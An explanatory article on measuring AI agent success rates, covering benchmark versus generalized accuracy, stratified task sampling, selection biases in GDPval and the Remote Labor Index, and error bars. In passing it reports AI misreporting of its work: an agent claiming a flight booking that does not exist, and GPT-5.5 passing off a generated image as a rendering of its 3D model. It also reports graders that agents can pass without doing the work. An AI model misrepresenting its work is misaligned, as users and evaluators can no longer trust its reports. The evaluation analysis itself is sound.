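# Measuring AI success rates across a class of tasks, not only on a fixed test set

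## What a success rate is a rate of

The success rate of an AI system is the share of its attempts at a set of tasks that end in an acceptable result. Developers publish success rates when they release a model, and companies use them to decide whether to give it work such as fixing software bugs or handling refund requests. The figure usually comes from a benchmark, a fixed list of test tasks that evaluators give unchanged to every system. A company usually wants to know how the system will do on next month's bugs and refund requests, which are not on the list, so it treats the figure as an estimate for the whole class of work. This is a statistical inference from a sample to a population, and whether it is sound depends on where the test tasks came from, how many there are, and how much the system's results vary between tasks and between repeated attempts at the same task.

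### The parts of a test

A *task* is one concrete piece of work with a starting state and a criterion of success. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives two examples. In the first, the starting state is a code base that lets people log in with an empty password, and the corrected code must pass tests that submit empty and missing passwords. In the second, a frustrated customer wants a refund. A second language model often plays the customer in such tests. To succeed, the system must, among other things, verify the customer's identity, keep the refund within a limit and resolve the ticket.

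A *run* is one attempt by one system at one task (Anthropic's word is "trial"). A language model's output is usually partly random, so the same system can succeed at a task in one run and fail in the next, even when nothing has changed. The chance that it succeeds at a given task in a single run is its *per-task success probability*. This probability can differ between tasks. Anthropic gives the example of an agent with a 90% chance on one task and a 50% chance on another.

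The *grader* decides whether a run succeeded. It may be a test program, a person or another model. For many tasks it has to check the state after the run, because an agent can say it has booked a flight when the airline's database holds no reservation. "Success" in a success rate means acceptance by the grader, which occasionally differs from success in the ordinary sense. Anthropic reports that its model Opus 4.5, working on a flight-booking task from the customer-service benchmark τ2-bench, found a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the customer a better solution, but failed the test as written. A competent agent may also fail because the task is flawed, for example if the instructions ask for a script without saying where to save it and the tests check only one location.

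A language model on its own only produces text. To fix a bug, it needs software that passes it instructions, gives it tools such as a file editor, carries out the actions it chooses and returns the results. Anthropic calls this software the agent harness, or scaffold, and the model and harness together form an *agent*. Evaluators measure the two together. The same model in a different harness is a different agent and may have a different success rate.

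A *fixed test set* is a benchmark's unchanging list of tasks. SWE-bench Verified, for instance, consists of issues from popular Python projects on the code-hosting site GitHub, and its grader accepts a solution only if it makes the failing tests pass without breaking any others. A *task class* is all the tasks a claim is about, together with how often each kind occurs. "Refund requests to this shop over the coming year" describes a task class, and so does "bugs in Python software", though much less precisely.

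### Two quantities behind one number

Suppose an agent handles 70 of 100 test refund requests correctly and the evaluator reports "70% success". The figure might describe how the agent does on these 100 requests, or how it would do on the population of requests they represent.

In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gave the two quantities separate names in its publication AI 800-3, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey et al., 2026). *Benchmark accuracy* is performance on a fixed benchmark, and *generalized accuracy* is performance on all potential test items similar to those in the benchmark. According to NIST's announcement, *New Report*, evaluators often publish a single figure and may leave it unclear which of the two they want to measure.

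Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, supplies symbols that fit both definitions. Number the tasks in the test set from 1 to n, and let xᵢ be the agent's success probability on task i. Then

benchmark accuracy = (x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ) / n

Now let x, without a subscript, be the agent's success probability on a task that someone draws at random from the population, where common kinds of task come up often and rare kinds seldom. Then

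generalized accuracy = μ = E[x]

where E[x] is the average of x over all the tasks that such a draw could produce.

An evaluator observes neither quantity directly. On each task i, she sees only a score sᵢ, which is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Miller writes it as sᵢ = xᵢ + εᵢ, where εᵢ is the luck of the particular run. The reported success rate is the average of these scores, and evaluators commonly use it to estimate both benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy. The ambiguity is easy to miss partly because the estimate can be the same number under both readings, even though its uncertainty differs.

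The true values can differ widely, though. Suppose half of the 100 test requests are simple and half involve a dispute, and the agent succeeds on 90% of the simple ones and 50% of the disputes. Its benchmark accuracy is 70%. If the evaluator uses the test set to represent requests at a shop where 80% are simple, the agent's generalized accuracy is 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 50%, or 82%. For a shop where 80% are disputes, the same agent and test set give a generalized accuracy of 58%.

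NIST's phrase about items "similar to those in the benchmark" doesn't specify a population, so an evaluator who wants to claim generalized accuracy has to name one. Miller assumes that the questions in a test were drawn at random from a "super-population", which he describes as hypothetical, infinite and unseen. The mathematics depends on this assumption, but no formula can establish whether it holds for a given benchmark, because that depends on how people built the benchmark.

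Benchmark accuracy is sometimes what an evaluator needs. A team may keep a list of tasks that its agent could do last month and rerun them after every update to see whether anything has broken. Anthropic calls such a list a regression eval and expects a success rate near 100% on it. The team is checking only those tasks, so it doesn't need to consider the wider population of tasks. If it wants to say that the agent "can handle refunds", it needs generalized accuracy.

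### Agent A and agent B

Even a correct figure for generalized accuracy doesn't show how an agent's successes are distributed across tasks, which matters a great deal to anyone who delegates work. Suppose two agents attempt the same class of tasks. Agent A always succeeds on 70% of the tasks (x = 1) and always fails on the other 30% (x = 0). Agent B succeeds on each task with probability 0.7 (x = 0.7). Both have a generalized accuracy of 70%.

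Running agent A once on every task in a test set shows which of those tasks it will ever fail. If the failed tasks share a feature that is visible before work starts, such as the customer having paid with two cards, the company can use that feature to identify the failures among new requests and route them to a person. Agent A then does the remaining 70% of the work without error. The company can't do this with agent B, because its failures on one pass through the test set don't help predict where it will fail on the next. If the company sends 30% of requests to a person anyway, agent B still fails on 30% of the requests it keeps, so 21% of all requests fail even if the person never makes a mistake. If someone can tell a good result from a bad one, a second run does help agent B, which succeeds at least once in two runs on 91% of tasks, while agent A stays at 70% however many times it runs.

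Researchers at Princeton University raised this distinction with NIST in March 2026, in response to its draft guidance on benchmark testing. According to their *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), an agent that always fails on the same "identifiable" tasks can have the same accuracy as one whose failures vary from run to run, but only the fixed pattern lets a company aim its precautions at the weak spots. The tasks need to be identifiable because an agent could fail on the same 30% of tasks every time without anything visible distinguishing them from the rest, and the company would then know only which of the tasks it had tested would fail. A permanent failure may also come from a flaw in the test. Anthropic warns that when a frontier model fails a task in every one of many runs, the most likely explanation is a broken task, so some of agent A's 30% might turn out to be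 bad questions.

The two agents also show how benchmark accuracy can differ from generalized accuracy. Agent B's benchmark accuracy is 70% on any test set, since it has the same chance of success on every task, but its observed score varies between runs, perhaps from 66 out of 100 to 73. Agent A's observed score on a given test set never changes, but it depends on which tasks are in the set. Agent A might be able to do 76 of the tasks on one list of 100 and 65 on another. An evaluator who runs agent A three times on the first list gets 76% each time. This is a precise measure of its accuracy on those 100 tasks, but she may mistake it for a precise measure of its generalized accuracy, which is still 70%. More runs on the same list would not reveal the difference.

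Real systems fall between these extremes, and where they fall depends on the tasks. In an analysis of 22 models, NIST found two groups of tasks with the same average success rate, about 83%, but one group was closer to agent A's pattern and the other to agent B's.

### The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy

Psychologists ran into the same problem decades earlier, with words instead of tasks. Experimenters would test people on a few dozen chosen words and report the result as a finding about language. Herbert Clark named the problem in his 1973 article *The Language-as-Fixed-Effect Fallacy*.

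Ball, Chen and Herley (2024), in *Can We Count on LLMs?*, retell a thought experiment that Clark took from an earlier article by Coleman. One experimenter believes that people perform some task, such as spelling, better on nouns than on verbs. Another believes the reverse. Both are wrong, because people do equally well on nouns and verbs across the whole language. The first experimenter picks some nouns and verbs at random, recruits participants, and finds a statistically significant advantage for nouns. The second picks other words at random and finds a significant advantage for verbs. Each result might well hold up with new participants, because the nouns on the first list really are easier than the verbs, and the reverse is true of the second list. But the first experimenter has published a fact about her word list as if it were a fact about nouns in general. Recruiting more participants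 would make her more certain only of the difference within her list.

The name comes from statistics, where a *fixed effect* stays constant across the relevant population, so that the particular choice makes no difference to the general claim, and a *random effect* varies. The experimenters in the story treated their participants as a sample of people but forgot that their words were a sample too. Forster and Dickinson, in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, simulated such experiments and found that in extreme cases two common tests produced false positives at ten or more times the intended rate. At ten times the intended rate, a test meant to produce a false positive in one of every twenty experiments would produce one in half of them.

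Raaijmakers et al. (1999) wrote in *How to deal with "The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy"* that Clark's critique had profoundly affected how researchers in the field analysed their data, but that misconceptions about it were common. The problem also persisted elsewhere in psychology. In an abstract quoted in the blog post *"The Generalizability Crisis" in the human sciences*, Tal Yarkoni says that a hypothesis in words and its statistical counterpart must refer to roughly the same set of hypothetical observations. He argues that most statistical tests in psychology fail this condition. The claim "The agent can handle refunds" fails it in the same way when it rests on an average over 100 listed requests.

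### Why the fallacy recurs in AI testing

Ball and colleagues at Microsoft Research looked for the fallacy in tests of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. They asked it to count how often one word occurs in a list made up of two words in random order, running each version of the question 500 times with a fresh random list each time. With 20-word lists of "mango" and "peach" in equal parts, GPT-4 was right 48.2% of the time. With the same kind of list and a slightly reworded question, it was right 76.2% of the time. With the original wording, the rate was 29.6% when the words were "airedale" and "aspidistra", and 30.8% when "mango" made up about 70% of the list. Chance variation between samples of 500 cannot account for gaps this large. Someone who tested only one version would have gotten a precise estimate of GPT-4's ability to count to twenty, while someone who tested another could have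 gotten a quite different one. The model is long out of date and the percentages are no guide to what current systems can do, but the spread between them illustrates Clark's point clearly.

The experiment also suggests one reason testers keep making this mistake. A person who can count mangoes can also count airedales, so it seems natural to treat counting as one skill, whatever is being counted. Ball and colleagues conclude that intuitions based on people are a very unreliable guide to which changes should make no difference to a language model. A tester who never varies the wording of the prompt or the items to be counted is assuming, without noticing, that neither affects the model's success rate.

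Benchmarks also invite the error because their questions are fixed. Giving every model the same test is useful, since most benchmarks are public and anyone can rerun them and compare results, but it makes it easy to forget that the questions are a sample. Reporting habits make this worse. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), AI researchers mostly present benchmark results as if they were synonymous with capabilities, so that a good score on a set of mathematics problems is reported as an ability to reason mathematically. Miller describes a culture in which the highest score is treated as the winner and printed in bold, often without a test of whether the lead is more than noise. He adds that the literature on AI evaluation has largely ignored what other sciences know about analysing experiments.

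The problem is more serious in AI evaluation than in psychology. The experimenters Clark discussed had a sample of people, so they could generalize to other people, even if not to other words. An evaluator with one AI system has no such sample. She can collect more runs or more tasks. More runs on the same tasks are easier to get, but they only improve her estimate of accuracy on that benchmark.

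Psychologists who study language now commonly use statistical models with *crossed random effects*, which treat both the people and the words in a study as samples from larger populations. Some AI evaluators have started to do the same. *DEPART* (2026), a study of seven language models on about 18 benchmarks in 54 languages, uses such a model and cites the psychologists' practice as precedent. In its publication, NIST recommends a related family of models, which it describes as established in other fields but still uncommon among AI evaluators.

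## Defining a task class and drawing tasks from it

An evaluator who wants to measure how often an agent succeeds across a class of tasks, such as fixing the bugs a software company's customers report, needs test tasks drawn from that class by a known method. Pollsters face the same problem when they study a whole country by interviewing only a thousand people, and most of their procedure works for tasks too.

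### From the class to a list of tasks

The company must first define the class, for instance as all the bugs that customers will report over the coming year, and decide how much each task counts. If every ticket counts equally, the success rate is the share of tickets the agent would close. If each ticket counts in proportion to the hours an engineer would spend on it, the rate is the share of engineering time the agent could take over. The weights can change the result a good deal. On the Remote Labor Index, a test that Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety assembled from freelance projects, the agent Manus completed 2.5% of the projects, but these were worth only $1,720 of a possible $143,991, or 1.2% (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, *Remote Labor Index*, 2025). Agents built on the models Grok 4 and Sonnet 4.5 each completed 2.1% of the projects, but the ones Sonnet 4.5 completed were worth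 about 50% more.

Next year's bugs don't exist yet, so the company has to draw from something it already has, such as the log of tickets its engineers closed last year. The list an evaluator draws from is the *sampling frame*, and it rarely matches the class exactly. A log of closed tickets leaves out the bugs that engineers gave up on, which are probably harder than average. It also reflects last year's product and customers, and the mix of work can change quickly. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with the freelance marketplace Upwork, finds that demand for freelance services is shifting and that clients are combining tasks in new ways. Weights based on old job postings may therefore no longer match the current mix of work.

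The company then sorts the tickets into *strata*, kinds of task on which it expects the agent's success rate to differ. Suppose the log holds 2,000 tickets: 1,200 bugs in a single file, 500 that spread across several files, and 300 that involve another company's software. A random draw of 150 tickets from the whole log would include only 22 or 23 of the last kind on average. The company can instead draw 50 from each stratum and later correct for the difference between the sample's mix of tasks and the log's.

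A random number generator should choose the tasks within each stratum. Every single-file bug then has the same chance of selection, 50 in 1,200, and the sample's success rate will, on average, equal the rate for the whole stratum. If an engineer picks "good examples" instead, she may favour tickets with clear descriptions, or ones she remembers because they were awful, and nobody can work out afterwards how her choices affected the rate.

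The company should also fix the success criterion before the first run, because the same output can pass under one criterion and fail under another. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested agents on work that staff at the research organization Epoch AI do regularly. The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the rubric items on average, but Epoch would have rejected or revised every output if a human employee had submitted it. Reading the 65% as a success rate would therefore be misleading, since the success rate was zero under the criterion "acceptable as it stands".

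Some tickets will turn out to be unusable, perhaps because the bug appears only on a server the company has since switched off. The company should record how many, since the unusable tickets may be harder or easier than the rest. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified when it evaluated o3 and o4-mini, because of infrastructure issues. Suppose a model solves 334 of the 477, or 70%. Its success rate on all 500 could be anywhere from 66.8%, if it would have failed all 23 missing problems, to 71.4%, if it would have solved them all.

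Evaluators also need a rule for scoring crashes and connection errors. When Epoch AI compared companies that host open models, it retried each question up to three times and counted any remaining errors as failures. On its own benchmarking site, it normally resolves such errors before publishing scores. A company that plans to run an agent in production has reason to count the errors, because its customers will experience them.

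### Weighting the strata

Write W₁, W₂ and so on for each stratum's share of the class, and p₁, p₂ and so on for the agent's success rate on the tasks drawn from that stratum. With H strata, the stratified estimate of generalized accuracy is

W₁p₁ + W₂p₂ + … + W_H p_H

Suppose the agent gets these results on the company's 150 tickets:

| Kind of bug | Tickets last year | Share of tickets | Tickets tested | Successes |
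|---|---|---|---|---|
| In a single file | 1,200 | 60% | 50 | 45 (90%) |
| Across several files | 500 | 25% | 50 | 30 (60%) |
| Involving another company's software | 300 | 15% | 50 | 10 (20%) |

The agent succeeded on 85 of the 150 test tickets, or 57%. The stratified estimate for the company's actual mix is 0.60 × 90% + 0.25 × 60% + 0.15 × 20%, or 72%. As with the two shops' refund requests, the gap comes entirely from the mix, because hard tickets make up a much larger share of the test set than of the tickets the company's customers send in.

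The estimate changes again if the company cares about engineering time and weights tickets by the hours they take. If the three kinds take an engineer 1, 4 and 12 hours on average, the 300 tickets in the last row account for more than half of all the hours. The estimate then drops to 44%, assuming the agent is as likely to fix a long ticket as a short one of the same kind. The company could truthfully report 57%, 72% or 44%, so a figure is hard to use without its weights.

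Weights correct for differences between strata, but not for poor selection within one. If an engineer had hand-picked the 50 single-file bugs, the 90% might be wrong, and multiplying it by 0.60 would not correct it. Weights also can't make up for a stratum with no tested tasks. Suppose the company had skipped the bugs that involve other companies' software because it couldn't recreate them. The other two strata contribute 69 percentage points, and the missing one could add 0 to 15, so the overall rate is between 69% and 84%. If the company averaged over only the tickets it could test, it would report 81%.

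### How benchmark builders usually choose tasks

Benchmark builders seldom draw tasks this way. They collect candidates and keep those that make sense on their own, that a program or a reviewer can check, and that current models find hard. These filters have good reasons behind them, since nobody can grade a task with missing files or learn much from one that every model passes, but the remaining tasks no longer represent the candidates.

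Keeping only self-contained tasks probably raises the score, because finding out what the client wants and where the data are is often a large part of an office job. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) tested this on *GDPval*, OpenAI's collection of tasks from 44 occupations. They cut the prompts to 42% of their original length on average, leaving out details such as where to find particular data in the attached files. GPT-5 did worse on the shorter prompts and struggled in particular to work out the context. The lack of conversation may lower the score. Most such tests allow one request and one reply, whereas at work a person can answer the agent's questions or send back a draft with comments. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that a professional who adjusts the prompt after a bad result would probably get a better one next time.

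Keeping only tasks that are easy to check can raise or lower the score, depending on who or what does the checking. Programs can check code and calculations, and Hong and colleagues found that agents did better on clearly defined work of this kind than on open-ended work that calls for judgement. Keeping only tasks that a program can grade is therefore likely to raise the score. The Remote Labor Index uses human reviewers, who look at the finished work in a web browser, so its builders left out back-end programming and desktop applications. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, a review of three such tests, point out that requiring work to be viewable in a browser tilts the set towards multimedia work. Models are generally weaker at multimedia work than at text, so this filter probably lowered the score.

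Selecting tasks because current models fail them lowers the score almost by definition. If a model can do 60 of 100 candidate tasks and the builder throws out 30 of those 60 as too easy, the model's score falls to 30 out of 70, or 43%. The Remote Labor Index has no projects from Upwork's Content Writing category, because AI systems could already do many of them and its builders thought they would provide little information. APEX-Agents, a test of work in banking, consulting and law, has tasks that its builders made harder using language models. Epoch removed a basic chart-making task from its set because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. The score falls most for the models that the builder used to select the tasks. For a later model with different strengths, the remaining tasks might be no harder than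 the discarded ones.

Other filters shift the measured success rate in directions that are hard to guess. The Remote Labor Index dropped most legal work because it contained personal information. It also let freelancers choose which old projects to sell, at an average of $41 each. They might have offered their best work or whatever was least trouble to hand over, and it isn't obvious which would be easier for an agent. Brand and Burnham suspect that removing private and proprietary information tends to simplify the data, which would raise scores, but nobody can measure the effect without access to the originals.

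### GDPval

OpenAI used national statistics to choose the occupations in GDPval. It took the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP, and from each it picked about five occupations with the highest total wages among those whose work is at least 60% digital. To estimate that share, OpenAI had a language model classify each activity that the US Department of Labor's O*NET database lists for an occupation, and gave more weight to the important and frequent ones. Another team could follow the same rules and arrive at much the same 44 occupations.

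The tasks were collected less systematically. For each occupation, OpenAI recruited professionals, with 14 years of experience on average, to write tasks based on their own work. They wrote 1,320 tasks, 30 per occupation, and the published results come from a subset of 220, five per occupation. The tasks were not a random sample from a record of the professionals' work. Experts rated the 220 tasks 4.5 out of 5 on average for representativeness, which is evidence that each task resembles real work, but not that the different kinds of work appear in the right proportions. By OpenAI's count, the 220 tasks involve 208 of the 1,470 tasks in O*NET, or 14%.

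Patwardhan and colleagues excluded physical work from GDPval, along with tasks that need extensive unwritten knowledge, personal information or proprietary software, and tasks that depend on communication between people. OpenAI's software also flagged draft tasks that looked too simple, such as five minutes' work, but the human experts made the final decision.

Every occupation supplies the same number of tasks, so each counts equally in the average regardless of how many people work in it. OpenAI had already calculated total wages for each occupation to choose the 44, and could have used them as weights. Weighting might change the average, because some occupations have low win rates for every model while in others several models come close to the human experts. Weighting would have its own problem, though, because each occupation's rate would be based on only five tasks.

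An expert in the occupation grades the work by comparing unlabelled deliverables from an AI system and a human professional and deciding which is better or whether they tie. At the launch in 2025, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of comparisons. According to Brand and Burnham, GPT-5.2 Pro had the top figure in February 2026, at 74%, with 60% wins and 14% ties. GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning setting had 50% wins and 21% ties. GPT-5.2 Pro therefore leads by ten percentage points if ties count as failures and by three if they count as successes.

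A deliverable can also lose the comparison and still be usable. OpenAI asked more experts to rate GPT-5's losing deliverables. They most often rated the work acceptable but weaker than the human's, and rated about 29% bad or catastrophic. A company that only needs usable work would count many of these losses as successes, although about 3% were catastrophic, with errors such as insulting a customer or giving a wrong diagnosis.

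GDPval is a broad collection of realistic office assignments, but it isn't a random sample of office work. Its 74% figure is the rate of wins and ties on assignments that experts wrote and that came with the necessary information. It doesn't mean that AI can do 74% of the work in those occupations, let alone produce 74% of GDP.

### The Remote Labor Index

The tasks in the Remote Labor Index are easier to defend as real work, because most are projects that freelancers had already done for clients. Mazeika and colleagues started with the 64 job categories on Upwork and removed those that involve physical labour, teamwork, contact with clients or results that take time to appear, such as improving a website's search ranking. After they also excluded easy, private and hard-to-view work, 43 categories remained. They advertised in each one, and the 358 freelancers they hired supplied 550 past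 projects. After removing unsuitable projects and adding some from outside Upwork, they had 240 projects in 23 categories.

Mazeika and colleagues didn't draw projects at random within a category or match the number in each category to its share of Upwork's business. As evidence that the set is representative, they note that the projects took professionals 28.9 hours on average, similar to a random sample of Upwork jobs. This comparison is useful, but a set made up entirely of video editing could have the same average, so it doesn't show that the two sets contain similar kinds of work.

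Human evaluators compare the agent's work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The "automation rate" is the share they judge acceptable. The best agent reached 2.5% at the launch in October 2025. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives 15.8% for Fable 5, 8.3% for Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. The same three lead the leaderboard on Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* page, which gives no confidence intervals. These rates correspond to 38, 20 and 15 successes out of 240 projects, although both organizations describe 230 of the projects as the private scoring set and the other ten as public examples.

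The rise from 2.5% to 15.8% reflects better harnesses and larger budgets as well as better models. In the first evaluations, each agent had an hour per project. The newer agents have up to 24 hours, a computer with more than 30 professional applications, and a second agent that criticizes the work until it approves the result or the budget runs out.

The human grading is more careful than in most benchmarks, but its reliability is hard to judge. Mazeika and colleagues report that evaluators agreed with each other 94.4% of the time. Because nearly all deliverables fail, agreement would be high even by chance. Two evaluators who each accepted a random 2.5% of deliverables would agree 95% of the time. The team's other checks are more informative. It re-examined every deliverable that evaluators had accepted, and two team members checked comparisons from 50 random projects and found no wrong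 rejections. The team calculates that this last result is still compatible with wrong rejections in up to 5.8% of cases, more than twice the success rate at launch.

People describe both GDPval and the Remote Labor Index as tests of economically valuable work on a computer, but the same model can score very differently on them. GPT-5.2 won or tied 71% of GDPval comparisons at its highest reasoning setting and completed 2.5% of Remote Labor Index projects at a medium one. The difference in settings may explain a little of this gap, but the difference in tasks explains more. GDPval consists mostly of research and writing that takes a professional about a day, while the Remote Labor Index includes many 3D models, animations and pieces of music that take several days. Neither figure can be used as the success rate on all economically valuable computer work.

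### When the grader accepts the wrong thing

Even a well-drawn sample gives a misleading success rate if the grader accepts wrong results. τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench, includes airline requests that an agent should refuse, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) tested an agent that returned an empty response to everything, and it scored 38%, higher than an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Presumably a proper refusal and an empty response leave the airline's records in the same state, so a grader that checks the records passes both.

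Zhu and colleagues classify this as a fault in the tasks, because an agent can pass them without the ability they are meant to test. As a result, an agent that scores 38% overall might be handling more than a third of all requests properly, or doing nothing. Reporting the possible and impossible requests as separate strata would distinguish these cases, since an agent that does nothing should fail every request that requires a change to a booking.

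Zhu and colleagues examined ten benchmarks and found that seven had graders that didn't reliably show whether the agent had succeeded. On SWE-Lancer, a test built from freelance programming jobs, they found that an agent could score 100% without completing a single job. They also found that KernelBench, which tests code for graphics processors, overstated the rate of correct programs by 31 percentage points because its tests didn't cover enough cases.

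Using a language model as the grader can distort the rate too. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge for the Remote Labor Index and adjusted it until it matched the human evaluators' 3.3% average acceptance rate for four earlier agents. On two newer models, the judge accepted far more work than human evaluators did, 17.9% compared with 6.25% for GPT-5.5 and 18.8% compared with 8.33% for Opus 4.8. GPT-5.5 had passed off a generated picture of a bathroom as a rendering of its 3D model, which a judge could discover only by opening the 3D model.

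A judge with a fairly small error rate can turn a true success rate of 6.25% into a measured 17.9%. If it never rejects good work, it needs to wrongly accept only about 12% of the failures, because failures make up nearly 94% of the total. If the agent truly succeeded 80% of the time, the same error rate would add only two or three points. The judge ranked the models in roughly the right order, so it can still help a developer compare two versions of an agent, but its scores don't measure how much of an agent's work a company would find acceptable.

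GDPval's automated grader agrees with human experts 66% of the time, on a scale that gives half credit when one side calls a tie. The experts agree with each other 71% of the time. The grading criterion depends partly on taste, so even a perfect copy of one expert would often disagree with another.

### Working without a list of all tasks

Nobody has a list of all bugs, let alone all remote work, and no list could include projects that clients haven't thought of yet. A sceptic might say that this makes random sampling impossible for the classes people care about, and that talk of strata and weights only makes a convenient collection of tasks look scientific. Existing catalogues don't solve the problem. O*NET lists kinds of activity rather than individual pieces of work, and Mazeika and colleagues decided against it partly because even its most detailed level has entries like "Read materials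 to determine needed actions." They used Upwork's categories instead, so their results and GDPval's divide digital work into different categories.

The sceptic is right about "remote work" and "the economy", but the software company has a log. If it draws tickets at random from the log, it can say that the agent would fix about 72% of the bugs its engineers closed last year, counting each ticket once. Applying this figure to next year's bugs assumes that they will be similar. The company can state that assumption and check it as new tickets arrive. Hong and colleagues also used a narrow frame, the regular work of one employer, Epoch. We can infer little about offices in general from their results, but Epoch can use them to decide which of its own tasks to hand over.

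This defence works only if the claim is limited to tasks in the frame. Mazeika and colleagues concluded from their launch results that most economically valuable remote work is far beyond current agents, but they had tested only 240 projects, after removing a category of work because AI could already do much of it. The data supported the narrower claim that the best agent produced acceptable work on 2.5% of a set of mostly visual freelance projects that needed no contact with the client. Brand and Burnham consider both tests useful but say that neither is as broad as its name suggests, because there is far more remote labour than the Remote Labor Index contains and GDP has many more sources than GDPval covers.

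## Error bars for the tested tasks and for the whole class

The stratified estimate is that the software company's agent would fix 72% of last year's tickets. To judge how far off this estimate could be, the company needs its *standard error*, the typical gap that chance alone causes between an estimate and the true value. When the possible errors follow a bell curve, the range within 1.96 standard errors of the estimate contains the true value 95% of the time, and evaluators report it as a 95% confidence interval. A success rate can estimate either benchmark accuracy or generalized accuracy, and the two need different standard errors.

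### The luck of the runs and the luck of the draw

Suppose an evaluator draws M tasks at random from the class and runs the agent N times on each. Each run scores 1 if the agent succeeds and 0 if it fails. If the agent succeeds on task i with probability xᵢ, the score of a single run has variance xᵢ(1 − xᵢ). This within-task variance is largest when the agent succeeds half the time and zero when it always succeeds or always fails. Averaging N independent runs divides this variance by N.

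If the evaluator wants benchmark accuracy, the tasks are given and the luck of the runs is the only source of error. Averaging over M tasks then gives

variance for the test set = (average of xᵢ(1 − xᵢ) over the M tasks) / (M × N)

If she wants generalized accuracy, she also has to allow for the luck of the draw, since another draw would have produced other tasks with other success probabilities. Let τ² be the variance of x across the whole class, which is the between-task variance. The average of M independent draws of x has a variance of τ²/M. By a standard result, the law of total variance, this adds to the variance from the runs. With w for the average of x(1 − x) over the class,

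variance for the class = (τ² + w/N) / M

The formula appears in Miller's 2024 paper, and *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) derives it step by step for agents. More runs per task shrink w/N towards zero but leave τ²/M unchanged. After a million runs per task, the evaluator would know almost exactly how the agent does on these M tasks but would still have seen only M tasks from the class. Only a larger M reduces both parts.

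The correct formula depends on what would stay the same if someone repeated the evaluation. In *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation*, Ye (2026) points out that a repeat of a fixed benchmark would use the same problems, so differences between the problems are not sampling noise.

The two variances always add up to μ(1 − μ), where μ is the generalized accuracy. An agent with a 70% success rate therefore has 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 to split between them. For agent A, which always succeeds on 70% of tasks and always fails on the rest, all of the 0.21 is between tasks. For agent B, which has a 70% chance on every task, all of it is within tasks. With 100 tasks and ten runs on each, this gives the following standard errors:

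| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Between-task variance | 0.21 | 0 |
| Within-task variance | 0 | 0.21 |
| Standard error for the test set | 0 | 0.0145 |
| Standard error for the class | 0.046 | 0.0145 |
| Standard error if all 1,000 runs count as separate tasks | 0.0145 | 0.0145 |

The last row shows the standard error an evaluator gets by pooling the runs and applying the textbook formula, √(0.7 × 0.3 / 1,000). This figure is correct for agent B, both for the test set and for the whole class. For agent A, it is too large for the test set, where the agent's score would never change, and about three times too small for the class. If agent A scores 70%, the correct 95% interval for the class runs from 61% to 79%, while the pooled one runs from 67% to 73%.

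With one run per task, the class formula gives 0.046 for both agents. A single pass over the test set is therefore enough for a valid error bar on generalized accuracy, even if the evaluator doesn't know which kind of agent she has. It isn't enough for an error bar on benchmark accuracy, because with one run per task she can't tell whether the agent always fails a task or failed it by chance.

### Counting runs as tasks

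Milletarì and Kundu simulated the mistake of pooling repeated runs as if each were a separate task. They gave each of 20 imaginary tasks a random success probability between 0 and 1. With 20 runs per task, the mean success rate was 0.4825. Its standard error was 0.073 when they grouped the runs by task and 0.025 when they pooled all 400 runs. Random variation between runs of the same task contributed a standard error of only 0.020 by itself. When they increased the number of runs per task to 100, the pooled standard error kept shrinking, while the correct one was still limited by the small number of tasks.

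The true mean in this simulation is 0.5. Both intervals contain it, but the pooled interval does so by luck. If the simulation were repeated many times, the success rate would be more than 1.96 pooled standard errors from 0.5 nearly half the time, instead of the nominal 5%.

*How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (Zhou, Wen and colleagues, 2026) measured the size of the mistake on real models. Sixteen models each attempted 99 recent problems from LeetCode, a programming exercise site, five times under each of two prompts. LeetCode's own judge determined whether each program passed. The pooled interval was typically about half as wide as it should have been for new problems and about twice as wide as it should have been for these 99.

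On average, a model tested by Zhou and colleagues either passed all five runs or failed all five on about 80% of the problems, so the models were much closer to agent A than to agent B. More runs per problem therefore can't reduce the uncertainty about the class much. Going from one run to infinitely many divides the variance by at most 1 + w/τ², which had a median of 1.34 across the models. A confidence interval for the class would therefore narrow by at most about 14% for the median model and 23% for the model whose answers varied most.

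These figures come from one benchmark and one temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is. Zhou and colleagues used 0.3 for most models, a fairly low value. A higher temperature would probably have produced more variation between runs. Repeated runs would also reduce the variance more on a test with more problems of medium difficulty. In an example by Miller, where success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, two runs per question cut the variance by a third compared with one run, four cut it by half, and no number of runs can cut it by more than two thirds.

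Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero to make the model give the same answer every time. Suppose a model answers true-or-false questions, and its chance of being right is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the questions. At temperature zero it always gives its more likely answer, so it always succeeds on questions where that chance was above one half and always fails on the others. This removes the within-task variance but triples the between-task variance, from 1/12 to 1/4, and extra runs can't reduce the between-task variance. The model becomes something like agent A. Its success rate may also change, in which case the evaluator is measuring a different system from the one people will use.

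### Task families

The class formula assumes that the evaluator drew each task independently. Many benchmarks contain task families, such as several questions about the same passage or several bugs in the same module. If the agent misunderstands the module, it will probably fail on every bug in it, so the evaluator learns less from five bugs in one module than from five bugs in five different modules.

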